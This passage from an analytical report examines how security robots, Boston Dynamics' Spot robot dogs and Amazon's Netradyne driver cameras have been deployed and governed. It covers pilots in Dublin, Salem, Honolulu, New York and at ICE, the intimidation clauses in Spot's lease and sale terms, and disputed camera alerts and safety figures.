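The absence of arrests does not prove the robot failed, because a robot that deterred every thief would also lead to no arrests. Counts of thefts and damage in the garage before and during the patrol would have been more useful, but Knutsson reports that the city collected no other performance measures. Dublin also installed gate arms and mirrors at the garage, which would have made any change in crime harder to attribute to the robot.

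For three months in early 2026, Salem, Oregon, used three robots from Daxbot, an Oregon company, in a downtown parking garage. The city's stated purpose was to deter trespassing, which was closer to the disputed purpose in San Francisco. The robots recorded license plates, photographed vehicles that broke the garage's rules and shared data with the police. Trespassers can include both car thieves and people sheltering from the rain, and the published account does not break down who the robots encountered or describe what the police did with the data.

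The city ended the pilot in April, saying it had no more funding for robot security. Police sergeant Trevor Morrison said complaints about the garage have been "drastically down" since then, but he could not say whether traffic-calming devices or "residual results" from the patrols were responsible. If the same drop had come during the pilot, it could easily have been credited to the robots, as with the 46% figure.

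### Why public programs ended

| Deployer | Outcome | Reason the deployer gave |
|---|---|---|
| Huntington Park police | Renewed for a sixth year in 2024 | Not applicable |
| City of Hayward | Not renewed in 2020, after two years and more than $137,000 | Finances during the pandemic |
| New York City, Times Square | Pilot expired in 2024 | None |
| San Antonio International Airport | No lease after a one-month test in 2024 | Trouble with badge scanning, communication and navigation |
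| City of Dublin | Ended in May 2026 | Did not fully meet operational needs |
| City of Salem | Ended in April 2026 | No additional funding |

None of these deployers said it stopped because people objected to the robot's purpose. Objections did help end the San Francisco shelter's patrol and the New York police's lease of a robot dog, but both had drawn a public outcry. The official reasons may be incomplete, since "operational needs" can cover almost anything and a city has little to gain by announcing that its robot was unpopular. But the faults in San Antonio and the pandemic's effect on city budgets were real problems, so the 13 endings in the Proof News count should not all be treated as victories for critics of surveillance.

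Cost and performance are also weak limits on a contested use. A city that drops a robot because it gets lost has not decided whether the robot should have been watching people, and the city can hire a better one later. Hayward had planned to examine detailed crime statistics only if it renewed the contract.

### Purposes stated in advance

Knightscope's marketing described contested uses more openly than its customers did. In 2017 the company had denied that the San Francisco robot was there to clear homeless people. Nineteen months later it published *How Security Robots & AI Are Deterring Extended Loitering and Criminal Vagrancy* (2019), a sales page that explained how a K5 could make people leave. Its flashing light and patrol sound, which had a volume the client could adjust, would make a place unpleasant to stay in. When it detected a person, it could play a message telling "unwanted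 loiterers" that it had noticed them and that they had to leave. Customers could also blacklist the phones of "criminal vagrants" and receive an alert when one of those phones came within about 400 feet.

Knightscope's 2021 list of successes includes a client that had kept "trespassers and substance abusers" from living at one of its sites. None of this shows that Huntington Park or Dublin used a robot that way. But a customer who uses a K5 to move people on is doing something Knightscope has advertised, so the company could hardly call it an unforeseeable misuse.

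In September 2021, Singapore's Home Team Science and Technology Agency, a government agency that develops technology for the police and other security services, began a three-week trial of two patrol robots named Xavier in Toa Payoh Central, a busy shopping and housing area. The agency itself announced their contested purpose, which was to look for "undesirable social behaviours", including smoking where it was banned, illegal street selling, badly parked bicycles, motorcycles on footpaths and gatherings that broke pandemic limits. The robots could alert a control center and display a message to the people involved.

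Publishing the list let residents see what the robots were looking for and argue about each item, which visitors to Salt Lake Park could not do. Publication did not settle whether a robot should enforce such rules. An agency could also add new items without changing the stated purpose, because the phrase "undesirable social behaviours" is so broad.

### What people would trade for safety

Public bodies rarely asked residents what they would accept. In the summer and fall of 2020, Marcu, Lin and colleagues interviewed 17 people in the United States by video or audio call for *Would I Feel More Secure With a Robot?* (2023). They advertised the study on social media as being about robots in public places, leaving out the word "security" so as not to attract only people with strong views on it. They showed each participant pictures of a K5 edited into an airport, a shopping mall, a grocery store,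 a playground and a residential neighborhood.

Nine participants were men, seven were women and one was non-binary. Ten were White, four Asian, two Middle Eastern and one Hispanic. No participants were Black or over 64, and the researchers thought that undocumented immigrants were probably missing too. Most participants had a college degree, and none had knowingly met a security robot. The interviews took place during that year's protests against police violence, which several participants brought up. The study is therefore useful for understanding the reasons people gave, but it can't show how common each view is, especially among the people police stop most often.

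Participants were willing to accept surveillance in return for crime prevention where they saw a heightened risk, such as at an airport. They generally objected to facial recognition, which they feared could identify people who had done nothing wrong, though one woman thought it excessive on a campus but reasonable at a crowded concert. Some women said they would feel safer in a dark parking lot with a robot than with a male guard, because a robot would have no bad intentions. One woman said she worried more about being attacked than about somebody having information on her.

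For others, a robot made a place feel more dangerous because they assumed something must have happened there. One participant accepted a robot at a playground by day but expected it to watch homeless people sleeping in the park at night and perhaps report them to the police.

Participants became more uneasy the less they knew about why a robot was there, who controlled it and what would happen to its data. A city might reassure the people the robot is meant to protect by explaining it. But if Stephens is right that uncertainty is part of the deterrent, the explanation might also weaken that deterrent, because thieves could learn that nobody is watching the video.

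### Police access to private robots in DeKalb County

Some newer programs let police use a robot that someone else operates. By July 2026, police in DeKalb County, Georgia, were working with robots run by Undaunted Robotic Security, an Atlanta company, at several apartment complexes. According to 95.5 WSB's *Robots join DeKalb County police in crime-fighting efforts* (2026), the company's operators watch the properties and send a robot from its charging dock when they see something that needs a response. They can speak through it and ask people to follow the property's rules. If they call the police, an alert appears on a map in the department's Real Time Crime Center, and officers can then see, hear and speak through the robot.

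Bryan Dinner of Undaunted said this saves the county resources and is safer for everyone, but he gave no figures in the report. DeKalb police used the robots' video to identify and arrest a suspect in a murder case, which is a more concrete result than any Dublin reported.

The arrangement also splits the deployer's role among three parties. The company runs the robots, the property's management sets the rules, and the police can take over the loudspeaker. A tenant's guest who hears a voice from a robot may therefore not know whether a police officer is speaking.

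## Robot dogs under a contract that forbids intimidation

Boston Dynamics, a Massachusetts company, has a written ban on using its four-legged robot, Spot, for intimidation. Knightscope's standard contract does not mention intimidation, so Spot is a better test of whether a developer can limit what customers do.

Spot weighs 75 pounds, about as much as a German shepherd, and can climb stairs and open doors. It can follow a mapped route by itself, but in police work an officer steers it with a tablet while watching live video. Kelly (2025) reports in *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing* that about 2,000 Spots are in operation worldwide. Most belong to industrial customers such as manufacturers and utilities, but more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada also use them.

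### What the lease forbids

The current version of Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* dates from December 2025. Clause 8.2 forbids the customer to turn the robot into a weapon, use it to support one, or use it "intentionally to harm or intimidate any person or animal". The customer must also ensure that nobody else does, so a police department could be in breach if one officer ignored orders and used the robot to intimidate someone. The clause also forbids using the robot for any illegal purpose.

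Clause 8.2 also bars "ultra-hazardous" purposes. A later clause describes these as activities in which the robot's use or malfunction can reasonably be expected to cause severe injury, death or extensive damage. Read literally, that could include approaching an unexploded bomb, which the company promotes as a job for Spot. The company probably wrote those words to protect itself from lawsuits, since the later clause makes customers who do such work bear the risk. But a customer can't tell from the text which bans the company means to enforce.

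Clause 7.10 requires police and other public safety users in the United States to adopt a use policy for Spot and publish its provisions before the first robot arrives. The policy "should address issues such as privacy, surveillance, civil rights, and weaponization". The users must also enroll in a basic training course. Elsewhere in the lease, public safety customers agree to prepare a communications strategy and review it with the company.

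The lease does not specify what the use policy must contain on any of these subjects or require the company to approve it. A department could permit patrols through homeless camps and still comply, as long as it published the rule. Residents could then at least hold the department to that rule. Huntington Park, by contrast, had no document setting out when police could use the K5's data.

### Finding a breach and acting on it

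Clause 7.9 lets Boston Dynamics inspect a leased robot during the customer's business hours, on ten days' written notice. An engineer might find a weapon mount or an unauthorized repair, but could not tell from the robot's condition whether it had frightened people. The company may also use the robot's performance and application data, but only to answer support requests and improve its products. It would therefore probably learn of intimidation from a news story, a complaint or the customer.

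Under clause 10.8, the customer is in default if the company receives "credible information" that it is violating, or intends to violate, the law or any material term of the lease, so the company can act on a planned misuse before anyone is hurt. A material breach is also a default, and clause 10.2 allows no time to fix it, whereas Knightscope's customers get 30 or 60 days. A customer could still argue for more time, because clause 10.4 allows 30 days to remedy a failure to observe "any other" material covenant.

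Clause 11 then allows the company to cancel the lease, demand all the remaining rent and claim damages that include the robot's replacement value. The company can also repossess the robot "wherever found, with or without legal process". The clause's opening words require ten days' written notice for every remedy, but the part on repossession allows it "without notice". In practice, a company is unlikely to remove a robot from a police station without the department's cooperation.

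### What changes when the robot is sold

Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2025) has the same date as the lease and repeats many of its bans, but it gives the company different powers.

| Power or duty | Leased robot | Sold robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Stays with Boston Dynamics | Passes to the customer on delivery, except for the software |
| Inspection | On ten days' notice | None |
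| Repossession | After a default | None |
| Action on credible information about a planned breach | Yes | No equivalent |
| Disabling the robot's functions | Not mentioned | Allowed after intentional harm or intimidation, use as a weapon or illegal use |
| Published use policy for US police | Required | Required |
| Company's ethical principles | Not part of the contract | Customer agrees to follow them |

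A buyer promises not to use Spot for a prohibited purpose, "and if you do, it is at your own risk". Using Spot for intimidation voids the warranty and automatically ends the software license, after which the company may disable some or all of the robot's functions.

That could be a stronger measure than repossession for a machine that depends on its software, since nobody has to collect the robot. But it applies only after the misuse has happened and the company knows about it. It may also need a connection to the robot, which the customer may not provide.

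Most of the police robots described below were bought, including Honolulu's, the Massachusetts State Police's and New York's current pair. Under the current terms, Boston Dynamics could not inspect them or take them back, though older sales may have had different terms.

### The ethical principles and the 2022 pledge

In its ethical principles, Boston Dynamics promises not to "authorize nor partner with" anyone who wants to use its robots as weapons or autonomous targeting systems, or in ways that violate privacy and civil rights laws. If people use its products for harm, the company says it will take unspecified "appropriate measures". The principles do not mention intimidation. The promise on privacy and civil rights covers only illegal uses, so it would not rule out filming a homeless camp where that is legal.

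In October 2022, Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers (Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree Robotics) pledged in an open letter not to weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software that enables them, and not to support others in doing so. They also pledged to review customers' intended applications "when possible".

Pusic and Garon (2024) point out in *Robot Dogs for Surveillance and Policing* that the quoted pledge leaves out other types of robots. The pledge also covers only weapons, so a company could keep it while selling robots to follow protesters or wake people sleeping on a sidewalk. The San Francisco animal shelter's use of its K5 would not have broken the pledge.

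A pledge by six companies also cannot stop a city from arming robots made by others. In November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to let police use robots carrying explosive charges against dangerous suspects when lives were at stake. The city reversed the decision in December after a public outcry.

Boston Dynamics explained the pledge as a response to "makeshift efforts to weaponize commercially available robots". In one well-known case, in February 2021, the art group MSCHF mounted a paintball gun on the company's own Spot robot and let people fire it over the internet. Boston Dynamics publicly condemned the stunt before it took place. The company easily learned of the misuse because MSCHF wanted attention, but a police department that misused a Spot would be less likely to publicize it.

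The company also says it works with prospective customers to understand their plans. It told Kelly that public safety customers must outline exactly how they will use Spot before it ships them one. Neither the ethical principles nor the company's account of the pledge names a buyer the company has refused, so outsiders can't tell whether this screening has ever stopped a sale.

### Honolulu's $150,045 thermometer

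Early in 2021 the local news site Civil Beat reported that Honolulu police had spent $150,045 of federal pandemic relief money on a Spot robot dog. According to the city's spending data, the robot was for taking temperatures at a tent site the police ran for homeless people. People could camp there legally at night under police supervision and were promised referrals to services.

Deputy Chief John McCarthy said the robot was "more than a 'thermometer'". It would let residents talk to medical staff by video, deliver food and supplies, and patrol the site with a thermal camera. Officers were doing much of this work, some on overtime. Another officer, Mike Lambert, told the city council that the robot could save between $117,000 and $242,760 over 90 days, or roughly $1,300 to $2,700 a day. His estimate apparently included the pay of officers who would otherwise have to quarantine after an exposure.

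The records suggest that the police used the robot much as they had said they would. Vice's *Police Outsourcing Human Interaction With Homeless People to Boston Dynamics’ Robot Dog* describes logs from September to November 2021 in which the usual entries were "temperature" and "dinner". On some days the robot lost its signal or stayed in because of the weather. The police later said they had used it more than 100 times in 2021 for temperature checks, interviews and telemedicine. If the total was close to 100, each use cost almost $1,500.

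Vice also obtained a police training document from September 2021. It barred officers from arming Spot or using it "to intimidate or harm any individuals", and required a commander's direction for tactical operations. Its ban on intimidation was arguably broader than Boston Dynamics' clause because it omitted the word "intentionally". But the police drafted the document months after buying the robot, and the public saw it because a journalist requested records. Boston Dynamics' current terms require a department to publish its policy before delivery.

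Wookie Kim, legal director of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Hawaii, called the use of robots in homeless people's health care "dehumanizing". Assistant Chief Darren Chun replied that the robot had reduced the risk of infection for residents as well as staff. Both points can be true. Neither Civil Beat nor Vice quoted anyone who lived at the site, so it is unclear whether residents found the robot frightening, useful or odd.

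The US Treasury's inspector general reviewed the purchase in 2021 and found it legally permissible. When Civil Beat covered the robot again in 2025, it had been unused for about three years. The department's programmers were looking for future tasks, "such as searches and surveillance". Kim objected that the police had bought a tool first and then looked for a problem to solve with it. Camron Hurt of Common Cause Hawaii, who also criticized the spending, asked why the police hadn't tried the robot on night patrols in city parks.

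Honolulu's idle robot shows a weakness in screening customers at the point of sale. Even if the police gave Boston Dynamics an accurate outline of the temperature checks in 2021, it would not have covered surveillance in 2025. A customer can put an old robot to a new use without placing a new order, so the company has no natural occasion to ask again. In its 2021 document, the department had already reserved the right to give Spot "other duties" after the pandemic.

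### New York returns one robot and buys two

New York police acquired a Spot in December 2020, nicknamed it Digidog and sent it to an apparent hostage situation in the Bronx. Members of the public, the City Council and civil liberties groups objected to its cost and its potential for surveillance. According to Pusic and Garon, the department ended the contract, worth about $94,000, on April 22, 2021.

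Two years later, in April 2023, Mayor Eric Adams brought the program back, announcing the purchase of two robot dogs and supporting technology for about $750,000, paid for with asset forfeiture money. TechSpot's *Boston Dynamics' Spot robot dogs could soon be working with ICE* (2026) reports that the city promised to use them only in life-threatening situations such as bomb threats. Adams called the announcement, which also covered other security devices, "the beginning of a series of rollouts". The Legal Aid Society complained that the police had not properly disclosed how they would use the dogs, and asked the department's inspector general to investigate whether the police had complied with the city's surveillance disclosure law.

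The protest kept the robot dogs out of police use for two years, until a new mayor who had campaigned on crime brought them back. Boston Dynamics' rules apparently played no part in the decision to drop the robots or the decision to bring them back. The police also now owned the robots instead of having them under a contract they could end, which under the current terms would leave Boston Dynamics with less control.

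In May 2023 the Los Angeles City Council voted 8–4 to accept a $278,000 Spot robot dog as a donation from the Los Angeles Police Foundation. The city set stricter public terms, requiring the police to report every quarter on how they use the robot, the results and any problems. Boston Dynamics' contracts require a policy before delivery but no such reports afterward, which would help show whether a department followed its policy.

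### ICE's purchase in 2026

On August 27, 2026, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) published a plan to spend between $1 million and $2 million on Spots. The stated purpose was inspection, "situational awareness" and hazard assessment in places that could endanger staff. ICE listed Fort Benning, an Army base in Georgia, as the place of performance without explaining why (The Next Web, *ICE plans to buy Boston Dynamics robot dogs without running a competition*, 2026). The next day, ICE posted a market-research notice with draft specifications and said it might not place an order (Caldwell, *ICE explores purchasing robot dogs in enforcement tech push*, 2026).

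Wriston and Chapin (2026), in *ICE buys $1.3 million in robot dogs from Connecticut company*, found a contract record for a $1,304,296 order that ICE signed on September 25. ICE bought the robots from RADeCO, an authorized distributor of Boston Dynamics robots, without seeking competing bids. They are for the agency's Office of Firearms and Tactical Programs.

ICE chose the Cerberus, RADeCO's version of Spot for bomb disposal and for detecting chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. It adds thermal and infrared cameras and long-range communications. The order covers accessories as well as robots, so it is hard to judge how many robots ICE is buying. The money would buy 17 at Spot's earlier list price of about $75,000, or five at the roughly $250,000 that Massachusetts police paid for each of theirs with add-ons.

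The equipment fits the stated purpose fairly well. Terpstra (2026) reports in *New records detail ICE’s plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'* that the robots are for searching hazardous areas such as tunnels at the southwestern border, and ICE's investigators also handle drug cases that can involve toxic laboratories. But other federal agencies do most nuclear detection, and Wriston and Chapin could not establish why a tactical office needed the full detection package.

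Officials' statements do not rule out other uses. A senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, told NBC News that the robots would not make arrests, according to Berkemeyer of the Daily Wire. An ICE spokesperson told Boston public radio that they could help in "hazardous, confined, or tactically uncertain environments". That description could fit an apartment that officers are about to enter, where a robot could open the door and film the people inside without arresting anyone.

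Boston Dynamics responded by listing Spot's usual jobs, such as gas detection and search and rescue, and stressing that it strictly prohibits any attempt to arm its robots. It did not answer questions about what it would do if a customer broke its terms or principles, according to NHPR's *ICE plans to buy robot dogs made in Mass*. By emphasizing weapons, the company also avoided the likelier dispute, since nothing in ICE's plan suggested that the agency wanted to arm the robots. Civil liberties groups were concerned about surveillance and intimidation by an agency already facing criticism over its use of force.

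Under Boston Dynamics' terms, ICE should have published a use policy before the first delivery, but news coverage of the purchase does not mention one. The order was due to run until November 24.

It is also unclear whether those terms bind ICE, because the agency bought through a distributor, RADeCO, and the sale terms are an agreement between Boston Dynamics and its direct customer. RADeCO may have passed the same conditions on to ICE, but the published details of the order do not show whether it did. If it did not, Boston Dynamics might have to rely on its agreement with RADeCO or on its control of the software.

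### Does "intimidate" depend on intent or effect?

Terpstra's report paraphrases the manufacturer as saying that no one may legally use the machines for "harm or intimidation". The lease is narrower because it forbids using Spot *intentionally* to intimidate, and neither contract defines the word. The sale terms forbid "intentional use of the Product to harm or intimidate", which could arguably be read to require only that the use be intentional, though this is a stretch because "to" still suggests a purpose. A Massachusetts judge would probably have to decide, because both contracts choose that state's law and waive trial by jury.

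Requiring intent makes practical sense because some people find Spot alarming no matter what it is doing. If their fear alone broke the contract, a utility could lose its software license because an inspection robot startled a passer-by. The clause also protects animals, so frightening a nervous dog might break the contract too. Few customers would sign a contract they could break so easily by accident.

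However, intent is easy to deny. Suppose the San Francisco shelter had leased a Spot for the same patrols. Its president could still have denied any wish to displace people, and Boston Dynamics could not have disproved this from the robot's route. The company could have checked the robot's effect more easily, by asking the people in the tents. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted by Kelly, argues that people's unease around robots has a reason and is more than "a psychological quirk." If so, a deployer that sends a robot among people who cannot avoid it should expect some of them to be afraid.

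A middle position would count an effect as intended if the deployer knew it was almost certain to follow. Tort law, which governs compensation for injuries, often treats intent this way. A first patrol past a row of tents might then be innocent, but a tenth might not be if residents had complained after each earlier one. This test would also give affected people some influence over a contract they are not party to, because their complaints would be evidence of what the deployer knew. Boston Dynamics could reasonably apply its own clause this way, but it has not said that it does.

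Any of these readings is hardest to apply when the police want to frighten someone. In 2024 a man in Hyannis, Massachusetts, took his mother hostage at knifepoint and fired at officers. State police sent in a Spot to corner him, and officers then used tear gas and caught him. John Ragosa, the trooper who operated the robot, said, "It did its job." He said the suspect was stunned and thinking, "What is this dog?"

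Using an unfamiliar machine to corner a man looks a lot like intimidation, even if the officers' main aim was to save his mother. Yet few people would want the contract to forbid it. Boston Dynamics itself advertises Spot on its *Government & Public Safety* page as a way to "investigate and de-escalate hazardous situations". The contracts contain no exception for lawful police force, so a department that uses Spot this way depends on the company not enforcing the clause as written. An explicit exception for people who pose an immediate threat to life would allow the Hyannis operation. It would also make clear that police could not use Spot to scare a family out of an apartment or people out of a camp.

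### What police gain and what a vendor can control

The main argument for robot dogs is that they can go first into places where a person might be killed. Bomb squads have used ground robots since the 1980s, and Spot's legs let it reach places that robots with wheels or tracks can't. In 2022 a man in St. Petersburg, Florida, crashed his car while trying to kidnap his son, and police sent a Spot to check whether he was armed. In 2024 another helped assess a chemical waste accident at a middle school in North Andover, Massachusetts. Ragosa said Spot runs for about an hour and a half on a battery, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for a drone.

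These examples make a good case for owning a few such robots, but they are individual successes and do not show how often Spot did better than a cheaper tracked robot would have. Pusic and Garon accept that the robots may be useful in bomb scares and hostage situations, but argue that these are too rare to justify buying the robots widely. Robin Murphy, a robotics researcher at Texas A&M University, also questions whether the extra mobility is worth the cost and complexity. A department that owns an expensive robot and has few bomb scares also has a reason to find other work for it, as Honolulu did.

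Critics also doubt that a vendor can control what happens once an operation begins. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, imagined ICE agents using robot dogs to herd migrants they were chasing. In FedScoop's *ICE plans for robodogs met with concern by privacy experts*, he said the practical checks would be the agent holding the controller, the network settings the government had chosen, and later lawsuits, oversight and public pressure, "not a vendor override". Beryl Lipton of EFF, the digital rights group, told Kelly that people cannot rely on a company's goodwill and that laws should govern how police use such technology.

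Eddington is right about the timing, since a chase may last minutes and the lease gives a customer ten days' notice of an inspection. Disabling a sold robot remotely could be faster, but Boston Dynamics would have to learn of the misuse, judge it from a distance and reach the machine through a network the customer controls. A live shutdown would also be dangerous. If the company mistook a hostage rescue for intimidation and froze the robot in a doorway, it could put officers and the hostage at risk. Police would have good reason not to buy a robot that its maker might switch off during a rescue.

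His objection is weaker for repeated uses. A patrol that passes the same tents every night leaves time for residents to complain, reporters to ask questions and the company to refuse repairs, end the software license or decline the next order. A published use policy can also help before an operation starts. Calo, who worries about the overuse of police robots, supports using them in situations that police have "specified in writing in advance".

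But a customer that loses access to Spot can buy a robot from another company. Before it ordered the Cerberus robots, ICE had spent about $78,000 on a robot from the Canadian company Icor Technology. Kelly reports that the Icor robot can do similar work to Spot and deploys smoke bombs.

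## Driver cameras sold as road safety and used to manage workers

Boston Dynamics' contracts forbid customers from using its robots to intimidate people, which most customers have no need to do. A similar ban is harder to write for driver cameras. An employer that wants safer driving has to do something about people who drive badly, so discipline can be part of the cameras' stated purpose.

In February 2021 Amazon confirmed that it was putting driver cameras in its delivery vans. Netradyne, a California company, makes the device, which is called Driveri. Claims Journal (2021) reported Amazon's statement that the cameras would give drivers "real-time alerts to help them stay safe". Nick Statt of the Verge wrote that Amazon also wanted to monitor drivers' behavior more closely.

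Most drivers of these vans formally work for small contractors that Amazon calls delivery service partners, not for Amazon itself. Netradyne developed the cameras, and Amazon and the contractors jointly deploy them, which matters when a driver wants to dispute a penalty.

### From an alert to a lost bonus

The device has four cameras, which face the road, the driver and both sides of the van. It records for the whole route, but managers cannot watch live. Its software looks for 16 kinds of event, including close following, hard braking, an unfastened seatbelt and signs of distraction or drowsiness. When it detects one, it uploads the footage, as Jay Stanley of the ACLU explained in 2021. It may also give the driver a spoken warning, such as "maintain safe distance".

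The clip goes to a Netradyne web page that both Amazon and the contractor can open, and the event counts toward a weekly score. Vice's *Amazon's AI Cameras Are Punishing Drivers for Mistakes They Didn't Make* (2021) describes an internal document that explained the scoring at the time.

| Event | How Amazon counted it | Contractor's rate for a "fantastic" score |
|---|---|---|
| Close following | One event whenever the gap to the vehicle ahead was 0.6 seconds or less | Typically 5 or fewer per 100 trips |
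| Distraction | Looking down, looking at a phone or talking on one | Fewer than 5 per 100 routes |
| Missed stop signs and red lights | One event for a stop sign, ten for a red light | 50 or fewer per 100 trips |

At 30 miles an hour, a gap of 0.6 seconds is about 26 feet. Few people would call that safe, so the threshold itself was not strict.

Each week Amazon rated every driver as fantastic, good, fair or poor, based partly on these events. It then combined the drivers' scores into a scorecard for the contractor, on which safety and compliance made up 40% of the score. One contractor told Vice that Amazon paid an extra 15 cents per package for a fantastic score. For a company that delivers 20,000 packages a week, that would be $3,000 a week.

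The thresholds applied to the whole company, so a few events could affect everyone. A contractor that sends out 20 vans five days a week makes 100 trips a week. Six close-following events in that week would put it over the usual limit for a "fantastic" score in that category, even if one driver had all six on the same crowded freeway.

The contractor then decided what to pass on to its drivers. One owner, who expected to lose several thousand dollars over unfastened seatbelts, texted staff that anyone with a single Netradyne event would automatically lose their incentive pay. That rule was far harsher than Amazon's, which allowed some events even for the top score. Other drivers lost prizes, such as rain jackets, or got angry phone calls.

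A poor record can also threaten a driver's job. In *What Trump Delivered for Amazon*, Eidelson (2026) used company records from a labor case to show that Amazon ranks each contractor's drivers on a leaderboard. Amazon can also "deactivate" drivers, ending their permission to deliver its packages. Amazon says the contractor may keep employing a deactivated driver in other work, but a contractor whose only customer is Amazon would have little other work to offer.

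These records show that Amazon has this power, but not how often Amazon uses it because of camera events. The deactivation that Eidelson describes in most detail had a different cause. Deion Steppes, a driver in California, had not completed a five-minute training video and struggled for days to log in to watch it. He then went weeks without pay while he waited for Amazon to reactivate him.

### Penalties for events drivers did not cause

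Some of the alerts that drivers complained about were wrong. A driver in Oklahoma told Vice that the camera mistook yield signs for stop signs and once detected a stop sign on a dirt road that had none. Girts, a driver quoted in Fortune's *Amazon delivery driver breaks down AI surveillance in vans* (2023), said the camera recorded a colleague as using a phone when he was scratching his beard. Better software could prevent such errors, and a person watching the clip could correct them.

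In other cases the camera measured correctly but the driver was not at fault. Derek, a driver in Los Angeles, said his camera gave him an alert whenever another car cut in front of his van, probably because the gap had fallen below 0.6 seconds. A more accurate camera would not help him, because the rule depends only on the size of the gap, regardless of who closed it. Netradyne tells Amazon's contractors in *Exclusively for Amazon DSPs* that its alerts are about 99% accurate. If an alert counts as accurate whenever the camera measures the gap correctly, that figure would include Derek's alerts as accurate.

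Drivers also reported alerts for driving carefully. A driver in Alabama got distraction alerts for checking his mirrors before changing lanes. Others stopped slightly past a stop sign to see around a bush, and the camera recorded a violation. Several began to stop twice, once for the camera and once to look for traffic.

Vice interviewed six drivers and one contractor, too few to show how common such alerts were. Drivers were still complaining in 2026, when they told Eidelson that cameras had flagged them for yawning, drinking water and having breasts that hid the seatbelt. The last error is more serious than the others because it mainly affects women, who cannot avoid it by driving differently.

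As early as 2021, an Amazon contractor could dispute an event through an online portal, and Amazon said its employees reviewed every appeal by hand so that mistaken events would not affect anyone. Four drivers and a contractor told Vice that an appeal was not possible in most circumstances. The contractor said there were too many events to review and too little chance of overturning one. At some companies, drivers could not get a manager to consider a complaint.

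Both accounts could be true, since Amazon may have reviewed every appeal it received while contractors filed few. A contractor had to spend time on each clip, so an appeal made sense only if the event might cost the contractor a bonus, even though the same event might matter much more to the driver.

Appeals seem to have become easier since then. Amazon told Eidelson that contractors and drivers can dispute events. In a guide for drivers, Top Priority Logistics, a delivery contractor, tells them to appeal unfair alerts in the Driveri app to get them removed from the scorecard. One example is an alert for distraction while the driver was adjusting the air conditioning. In its statement, Amazon did not say what share of disputes succeed, which would be the best measure of whether the process works.

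### The basis for Amazon's safety figures

Amazon has published several figures on the cameras' effects.

| Source of the figures | Accidents | Stop sign violations | No seatbelt | Distracted driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, April–October 2020 | −48% | −20% | −60% | −45% |
| Amazon's spokesperson, September 2021 | −48% | −77% (including signals) | −60% | −75% |
| Amazon's safety update, 2023 | −35% | Not given | Not given | Not given |

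The pilot covered more than two million miles of delivery routes, according to *Amazon ditching plans to monitor delivery drivers for mask wearing*. Amazon's statement about it did not give the number of accidents or describe a comparison group. The number of accidents affects how likely it is that the 48% drop was due to chance. If the vans covered the same distance before and after, a fall from 25 accidents to 13 would be 1.9 standard deviations (12 ÷ √38), which chance could produce fairly easily, while a fall from 250 to 130 would be more than six standard deviations. A comparison group matters because the pilot ran during the first months of the pandemic, when traffic was unusually light in many places, so a comparison with earlier months could overstate the cameras' effect.

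Amazon described the 2021 figures as comprehensive since the pilot, yet the reductions in accidents and seatbelt violations were the same as those it had reported earlier. Amazon repeated the figures when it later announced the cameras in the United Kingdom. The lower figure, from Amazon's 2023 update, is probably the better guide because it covers the whole US network. But the same update also lists better route-planning software and new electric vans with emergency braking, which may have prevented some of the accidents. Netradyne reports an even smaller reduction for its European customers, 23% within 12 months. Fleets may define accidents differently, so these figures do not show a trend.

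The figures on violations are weaker evidence than those on accidents, because the device that changes drivers' behavior also counts the violations. A driver who stops twice at a junction lowers the count without looking more carefully. Some drivers covered the cameras with stickers, which would also reduce the count, although the device treats an obstructed camera as an event.

Still, the cameras plausibly prevent some crashes. Seatbelt and phone use are easy to monitor, and a prompt warning can correct a lapse before it causes harm. Amazon quoted one US driver who said the technology made her a better driver. Girts said that nearly everyone she worked with hated the cameras but that "it's just for safety". Amazon also cites a British survey in which 93% of professional drivers said that cameras with safety feedback would make them feel safer, though the question, as Amazon describes it,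 did not cover pay.

A stronger study would install cameras in a random half of depots, record events silently in the other half, and compare insurance claims or police-reported crashes. It could also separate the effect of alerts from the effect of pay, which Amazon's figures combine, by giving some depots alerts that only the driver hears and others the same alerts tied to bonuses. If crashes fell equally in both groups, tying bonuses to alerts would add nothing to safety. If crashes fell further where pay depended on the alerts, Amazon would have a good argument for linking the two.

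### The cameras in 2026

Most of the vans now have the cameras. Jacobin's *Amazon Is Perfecting Total Surveillance of Its Workforce* (2026), a critical essay by a former driver, reports that clips still go to Amazon, the contractor and the driver. Rosenblum's *Amazon Workers Step Into Orwell's "1984" Every Time They Enter Delivery Vans* (2026) also describes the device as continually surveilling drivers.

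Amazon told Eidelson that only a limited number of trained staff review footage, and only after a specific safety event. It said drivers can turn the cameras off during breaks. In Britain, the company announced that the cabin camera would switch off automatically after the van had been still for 30 seconds, and that the device could not record sound. Even so, some American drivers said they stack boxes in front of the camera before urinating in a bottle. They may not know they can turn the camera off, may not trust the setting, or may not be able to rely on it in their vans.

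Companies also use the data outside the safety team. A company called Hera sells *Amazon DSP Performance Tracking Software*, which combines Netradyne files with a contractor's Amazon scorecards to produce scores and trends for each driver. Top Priority Logistics warns its drivers that alerts can affect the company's insurance renewal, its bonus and the number of routes Amazon gives it. An alert for looking at the air conditioning can thus become part of a driver's general performance record.

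Amazon also wants drivers to wear a newer device, camera glasses, outside the van. It aims to have 5,000 drivers wearing them by the end of 2026 and more than 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Amazon smart glasses will photograph homes, with no opt-out* (Constantin, 2026). The glasses give directions and take still pictures every few seconds while the driver is on foot. Viraj Chatterjee, who runs the project, said the intent "has never been stuff like surveillance". Amazon says it uses the data only to improve delivery and that wearing the glasses is voluntary. It could later change either policy, and drivers may find it hard to refuse a device that their contractor wants them to wear.

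Amazon's arrangements with trucking companies are less intrusive. Amazon Relay, its program for hiring truckers, offers companies an extra two to five cents per collision-free mile if they use dashboard cameras from Netradyne or three other suppliers. That comes to $2,000 to $5,000 for a truck that drives 100,000 miles for Amazon. Joining is optional, and the cameras share only "limited collision data" with Amazon.

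This shows that Amazon can reward safe driving without seeing every time a driver glances in a mirror. One drawback of the design is that collisions are rare, and a careful company may have one through bad luck. The design also limits only what Amazon receives, so the trucking company still gets Netradyne's full analysis of its drivers. Netradyne (2026) promotes the program together with its own driver scores and in-cab coaching.

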